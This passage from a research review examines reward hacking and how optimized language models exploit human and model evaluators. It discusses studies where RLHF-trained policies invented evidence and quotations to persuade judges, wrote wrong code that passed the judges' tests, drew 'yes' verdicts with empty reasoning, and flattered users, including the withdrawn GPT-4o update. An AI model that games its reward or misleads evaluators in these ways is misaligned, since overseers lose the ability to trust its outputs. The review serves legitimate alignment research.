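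The shape of a gold curve is much weaker evidence about the tail of the errors. If the gold score falls, the errors could be heavy-tailed, or they could be light-tailed but larger on bad answers. If it keeps rising, the errors could be light-tailed, or the search could have been too small to find the large ones. Aouad and colleagues assume a normal distribution for the gold scores, not for the evaluator's errors, so their assumption isn't evidence about the tail either.

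Experimenters could, however, use gold models to test what would happen if people made rare, very large errors. They could choose a feature that appears in one answer in 1,000 and add 20 points to the labeling score of every answer that has it, while leaving the final gold score unchanged. Among 90,000 pairs, about 180 would contain exactly one such answer. That answer would win nearly every time, and about 90 of those labels would be wrong. The error rate would be 0.1%, compared with 25% or more in the noisy runs described earlier. But nearly all 180 labels would favor the same feature, so a proxy might learn to reward it, and optimization could then make it common. The experiment would show how much damage such errors do and how soon, but their size and frequency would be assumptions until someone measured them in people.

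## A study in which trained answers misled human judges, and its failed replication

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies on rewards meant to imitate human judgment. They then asked people to judge the outputs and compared the verdicts with independently established answers. People judged the outputs less accurately after the policies were trained, but another team later found serious faults in the training.

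### Two tasks with independent answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, built on Meta's Llama 2 7B, chose one of the two and wrote an argument for it.

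The programming task used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems. A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a Python program for each problem. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

The team trained the policies with PPO, using two reward models for reading and a simple rule for programming. One reward model was task-specific and trained on 8,525 human evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was general and trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two chatbots' answers.

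For programming, there were too few human evaluations to train a reward model. In a pilot study, judges had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, which was higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness and nearly as high as the 0.63 between two judges.

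The final judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the policy before or after training. The team had already dropped candidates who were careless or blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining judges were probably harder to fool than an unselected group.

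This design measures the reward (the proxy score P), the judges' verdict (H), and the independent answer (V). A gold-model experiment has to represent these three quantities with two scores. Evaluator error here is the difference between two measured quantities, H and V, as with the games and simulated walkers.

### More approval for wrong answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
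|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed, so all three would have counted as successes if approval had been the final score.

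A false positive is a wrong output that a judge approves. The paper's abstract says the false positive rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. The relative increases were 59% and 62%. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates from questions that both the initial and the trained policy got wrong, about 100 per setting, so the increases can't come from a change in which questions the policy failed. If each output got one judgment, the standard error of the change would be about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the increases.

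The other figures in the table indicate that nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong outputs. Every error is either a wrong output approved or a right output rejected. If correctness had not changed, the increase in approved wrong outputs would be half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. Per 100 outputs, that is about 11 more approved wrong outputs and 5 fewer approved right ones with the task-specific reward, 8 more wrong and 1 more right with the general reward, and 14 more wrong with no change in right ones in programming.

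The judges seemed to try at least as hard after the policy's training as before. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The programming result comes from only ten judges and is barely significant.

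The judges' comments help explain the change. Both reading policies invented evidence, but the initial policy's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. The trained policy was more consistent. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

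The trained programming policy wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a judge had written, although it had never seen those tests. In one case where both policies' programs were wrong, the initial policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test. The trained policy's program passed all of the judge's tests but 26.8% of the benchmark's. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching.

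Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness and had people judge them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than with the imitation rewards. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the original effect. It is not a clean test for reading, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not push the policy to improve its arguments. Judges also often said they were unsure.

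### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), originally wanted to extend the study. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and again saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The policy Wen and colleagues had released, saved before reinforcement learning, already chose B 88.5% of the time. This made the team suspicious, so they inspected the code.

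Chandna and colleagues found that the policy had seen only the beginning of each story. The code cut it to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can read 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of cases, it did not. A policy that answered perfectly whenever it had enough information and guessed otherwise would be right only about 56% of the time.

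An even more basic problem was that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but none of the story, so it could not check quotations or claims about the plot. The task-specific reward model had also lacked the story during its training on human evaluations. A table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

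In programming, the code cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited the policy's answers to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

The team then repaired the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

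Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing story text, but another of their runs contradicts this. In that run, they kept the new language model and prompts but withheld the story from the reward model again and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement in accuracy. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The new language model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, but the team did not test them separately.

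The new prompts also describe a system that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, which would make invented quotations much less rewarding. The original human judges had no such help, so the repaired reward model had a better way of catching fabrications than they did.

Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling correctness. This definition can exclude what Wen and colleagues found, because a policy may be learning to make wrong answers more convincing while its reward rises and its accuracy stays near 50%. Only human judgments can show whether those answers mislead people, and Chandna and colleagues ran no human study.

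The repaired policy still got 28% of answers wrong. If people's false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, they would have approved fewer wrong answers, about 20 per 100 questions instead of 24, because the policy made fewer mistakes. Better accuracy could therefore make the policy safer to rely on overall, even if its remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

The critics agree that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly the incentive operates when developers train on paid annotators' labels in the usual way.

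### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues responded in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had deliberately used a flawed reward to simulate flawed supervision, but had not intended the policy to deceive people. They had not prompted it to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also pointed out that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that earlier studies of debate between language models had used judges who could not read the passage.

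Their defense of the reward model is partly convincing. People with only a few minutes to judge an answer about a long document can't check everything, and a reward model without the document is an extreme case of the same limitation. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, five times as long as the judges had. Even before reinforcement learning, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

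But the judges could search the story for a quotation, which the reward model had no way to do. The earlier debate studies also gave their judges help such as verified quotations or an opponent arguing for the other answer. Shortening the policy's input is harder to defend as a simulation of human limits, because it restricts what the policy can learn rather than what the evaluator can check. The original paper said that the effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices" and did not present any of this as a special setup.

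The claim about standard practice is therefore weakened the most, at least for reading. The missing text also makes it unsurprising that reading accuracy did not improve. Improvement may still have been possible, since accuracy rose in the run trained on correct answers, assuming that run used the same shortened stories.

The measurements of human error are much more secure. Nobody has challenged the judges' verdicts or the correct answers, and the faults in training don't change the fact that people accepted more wrong outputs after it. The experiment still shows that a policy can learn to mislead people it has never interacted with, even when nobody designed the reward to teach deception. The size of the effect is much less certain, and could be smaller with a reward model that has the information it needs.

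The programming result is weakened less than the reading result, because most prompts were complete and passing simple tests is a realistic standard for a hurried reviewer. But the researchers wrote the reward as a rule after watching how people judge programs, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a reward model trained on programmers' labels.

### Human error depends on the reward too

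The judges' false positives are evaluator error, but the policy was optimized against a reward model rather than against the judges. That reward model could assess only how an argument sounded, which probably pushed the policy toward persuasive writing much harder than a better-informed reward model would have. The judges had the story but little time, so some of the persuasive writing worked on them too. The rise in false positives therefore reflects both what people tend to miss and what the reward model could not check.

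The run trained on correct answers suggests that the same judges might have made far fewer additional errors if the policy had trained against a different reward. It would therefore be a mistake to build the 24-point increase into a simulated annotator as a measure of human fallibility.

Researchers could separate the two causes by training one policy against a reward model that is given the story and another against a reward model that isn't, with everything else the same. People would then judge both policies' wrong answers under the same time limit. If false positives rose only for the second policy, the reward model's missing information would be responsible. If they rose for both, people's weaknesses would be a more likely cause. No published study appears to have done this.

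The dispute also matters for gold-model experiments, because the information a gold model is given can determine the result. In the reading task, a gold model given the full story could have lowered the score of an answer that contained an invented quotation. Without the story, it might have rewarded the quotation as the proxy did, and the experiment would have recorded an improvement. Making the gold model larger than the proxy wouldn't help, because it still couldn't check the quotation without the story.

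### Later experiments with people

Later human studies have measured related effects, though none repeats the comparison of wrong answers before and after training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimized directly for persuasion in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. They trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

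Best-of-12 selection diverges by only about 1.6 nats per reply, so fairly light selection was enough to produce both changes. But the falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The selected replies also contained more factual claims in total, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than their inaccuracy did. Changing someone's opinion also differs from getting them to approve a wrong answer, since the new opinion may be reasonable.

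In a study of 835 people, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that adding training on preferences for persuasive text made a model hardly more persuasive than supervised training on persuasive arguments alone. The study did not measure whether the arguments were correct.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to that of Wen and colleagues. They trained a shopping chatbot on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter language model playing the customer. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the simulated customer could not. Two hundred people then used either this chatbot or one trained on feedback that the simulated customer gave after learning how a purchase turned out.

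Each person required a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buying a product without it scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

| Chatbot's training feedback | Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
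| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, although one served them much worse. That chatbot had all the product information, so its failures, unlike those in the reading task, can't be blamed on missing input. But Liang and colleagues did not show people the chatbot from before training, so we can't tell from the human results how much training increased people's errors. In simulation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell.

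They also tested their simulated customer against real ones. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose between two stores' chatbots, and the simulated customer agreed with the human majority every time. Ten matches are weak evidence, since a simulated customer that agreed only 74% of the time would still match all ten about one time in twenty. The scenarios also came from the training data, so they don't show whether agreement would hold for a heavily optimized chatbot. Still, the chatbot trained to please the simulated customer also satisfied real shoppers while serving them badly. Neither the simulated customer nor the shoppers could see the product information, which may be why the simulated customer was a good stand-in for people here.

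## What optimization exploits in people and in model judges

The simulated customer and the real shoppers shared a weakness, but other weaknesses may exist only in model judges or only in people. The best way to find out which are shared is to show the same optimized outputs to both, but few studies have done so.

### Drawing a "yes" from a model judge

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They gave a judge each problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer, and asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the judge was the current version of the model being trained.

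Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching a model trained on the correct answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to get "yes" answers with formulaic solutions that repeated the final result or declared it the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts compare this weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever the question suggests.

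Since the model judged itself, training could also have made the judge worse, but that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also peaked and then declined with two separate judges that never changed. Averaging the verdicts of four models from different developers didn't prevent the collapse either. Most of the panel endorsed the same empty reasoning, so a gold model similar to those judges might have too.

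Giving the judge correct answers did prevent the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and it declined only slightly at 1%. One plausible reason is that once the model can get a "yes" for almost any solution, the judge no longer favors correct solutions on problems where it lacks the answer. Most of the remaining pressure toward accuracy would then come from the few problems where its verdicts are reliable.

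No people judged these solutions. Anyone who checked the arithmetic would reject a wrong answer, no matter how confident it sounded, but a hurried reader might accept it. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in model judges but doesn't show whether people share it.

Other judges have failed in similar ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that model judges can give high marks to text with no real content. The useless answers that fooled the gold judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues also fooled GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. These answers had fooled the gold judge even though the team's instructions to it already included a rule against manipulative answers.

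*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically revised another model's prompt to improve it. The revised prompt made every explanation begin with boilerplate full of terms the judge favored. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Checking a model judge on a small tuning set can therefore greatly overstate how well it agrees with people.

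### Agreeable falsehoods

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people and a reward model prefer such answers to the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. To make the agreeable answers convincing, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which amounts to about 7.3 nats of optimization.

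The evaluators were crowdworkers and the reward model Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions, the reward model scored a falsehood that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, but the falsehood still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% is therefore probably due to the missing explanation rather than to the reward model favoring agreement.

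The crowdworkers compared the falsehoods only with the explained corrections, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. They mostly preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five people judged each pair without internet access. Sharma and colleagues expected their judgments to be more reliable because none of them was the user whose belief was in question.

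The reward model may have learned part of this weakness from people. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also increased that chance.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the preferred answers in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. These results support a similarly limited conclusion, that human labels can reward agreement in particular situations without teaching models to flatter in general.

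Optimization did not always increase sycophancy. One form that Sharma and colleagues measured was repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. This became less common with best-of-n selection against the Claude 2 reward model but more common during reinforcement learning.

They also ran best-of-4,096 on answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

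Some types of model judge also favor agreement more strongly than others. In the controlled comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues, chatbot judges preferred the more flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models preferred it about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of the pairs.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

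On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update that made GPT‑4o sycophantic had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

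Before the release, users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

This is good evidence that approval from ordinary users can hide a problem that other people notice. It is weaker evidence about how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison in which it removed only the new reward.

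The episode also shows why it matters whose judgments a gold model is trained to predict. Users rate replies to their own messages, while paid annotators usually rate replies to someone else's. A gold model trained on annotators' labels could therefore fail to capture how much people like being flattered themselves. An experiment with OpenAI's primary reward as the gold score and user ratings as the proxy might have revealed the growing sycophancy. If the two had been swapped, the same change could have looked like an improvement.

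### Arguments chosen to persuade a model

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, selected arguments that would persuade a model and then showed them to people. They used questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Only the models arguing for an answer could read the story, but the judges could see whether each quotation appeared in it.

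In a *consultancy*, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In a *debate*, two copies of the model argued for opposing answers. For each argument, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidates, and another copy picked the most persuasive. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer of the two.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
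| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People did better than the model in every condition. Even in consultancy, they did no worse on average with arguments selected to persuade a model than with no arguments. But the consultancy average includes consultants who argued for the correct answer, and people did much worse when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

Khan and colleagues used model judges to measure how accuracy changed as they selected more strongly for persuasion. Accuracy fell in consultancy because selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. It rose in debate, where selection helped the side arguing for the right answer more. How easily a policy can exploit a judge therefore depends partly on whether an opponent can challenge its arguments.

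There is less evidence from people on the direction of change, but it is similar. Khan and colleagues also showed people arguments from two weaker systems, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16. As consultants, these systems persuaded people less than GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 did, and people judged their debates less accurately. The underlying models and the questions also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stronger selection.

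People and models seem to find different things persuasive. Model judges rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5, implying that Claude would win about 69% of their debates. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude was smaller, implying a 59% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo. Yet people's results were very similar for Claude and GPT-3.5, and clearly different for GPT-4 Turbo. Model judges' ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to how much each system's persuasiveness mattered to people.

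Model judges and people also made different mistakes. Model judges favored longer arguments even when they were weaker, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Model judges were also overconfident, while people were underconfident in debates. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong human verdicts and found that people had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of the debate errors. Since people were wrong in 12% of debates, inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in about 3% of all debates. In a few cases, the judge's written explanation showed that they had clicked on the wrong answer by mistake.

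Some of these human mistakes may average out. Combining six people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debates to as much as 98%. Voting among repeated GPT-4 Turbo verdicts added only about four points. But the gain from combining people's verdicts could also come from averaging over good and bad debates on the same question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random human error.

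### The same essays before people and a model

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) come closer to comparing human and model judges directly under optimization. They had a language model revise each of 23 college application essays five times, using scores and advice from another copy of the same model. Three people graded each version with the same instructions as the model judge, without seeing the earlier versions.

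When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, it gave the revised essays much higher scores than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. For grammar and punctuation, both sets of scores kept rising. For the essay's ideas, detail and style, people saw little improvement after the first revision, and sometimes a decline. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, whose later essays also got higher scores from people.

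The weakness came mainly from the history that the judge and the author shared. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to people's. The gap between the judge's scores and people's also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier versions. This is encouraging for gold-model experiments, because a gold reward model scores each answer without such a history. But the optimization involved only five revisions and didn't change the model's weights, so a fresh copy might do worse at judging an author trained for thousands of steps.

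Bharadwaj and colleagues found weaknesses that didn't depend on a shared history. When answers were deliberately made vague or full of jargon, their reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time and chose these versions much more often than people did. People could declare a tie but the models had to choose, which probably exaggerates the difference somewhat.

The reward models' preference for jargon may still have come partly from human labels. In a sample of their training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. This slight preference could reflect better content in those answers, but a reward model that treats jargon itself as a sign of quality can favor it much more strongly than the annotators did.

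### How each kind of weakness affects a gold-model result

Suppose optimization adds a feature that doesn't change true quality, but each evaluator with a weakness for that feature raises its score by two points. The table shows how the scores change.

| Who overrates the feature | Proxy score | Gold score | Human approval | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, gold model and proxy | +2 | +2 | +2 | improvement |
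| Gold model and proxy | +2 | +2 | 0 | improvement |
| Proxy only | +2 | 0 | 0 | proxy error |
| People only | 0 | 0 | +2 | no change |

People and model judges both tend to favor answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user, although they differ in how strongly they respond to each trait. A gold model that shares a weakness with people can correctly predict that they will approve of the optimized answers, but researchers will record that approval as quality.

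**Weaknesses of models.** Vagueness, heavy jargon and text with no real content probably fool models more easily than people. If only the proxy has such a weakness, the gold score reveals a real fitting error, which could also occur in a reward model trained on human labels. The experiment exaggerates the danger only when researchers treat the proxy as a stand-in for a person, who would be harder to fool in this way. If the gold model has the weakness too, the experiment understates the danger.

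Human evaluators get tired, rush and click the wrong button, but a gold model processes every answer in full and has none of these weaknesses. It may also lack people's susceptibility to personal flattery if it learned only from annotators. In real training, a proxy could learn any consistent pattern that such weaknesses leave in the labels, and a policy could then exploit it. These patterns don't appear in experiments where a gold model supplies the labels.

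Accidental clicks are the least worrying of these because they mostly average out. Time pressure is different because it determines which flaws people can detect. Khan and colleagues chose questions that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time, but that fewer than half answered correctly after only 45 seconds with the story. The contrast is therefore larger than it would be for typical questions, but it still shows that the same text can be easy to judge with enough time and very hard without it. Hurried readers would tend to miss the same details, and a policy could learn to put its mistakes in those details.
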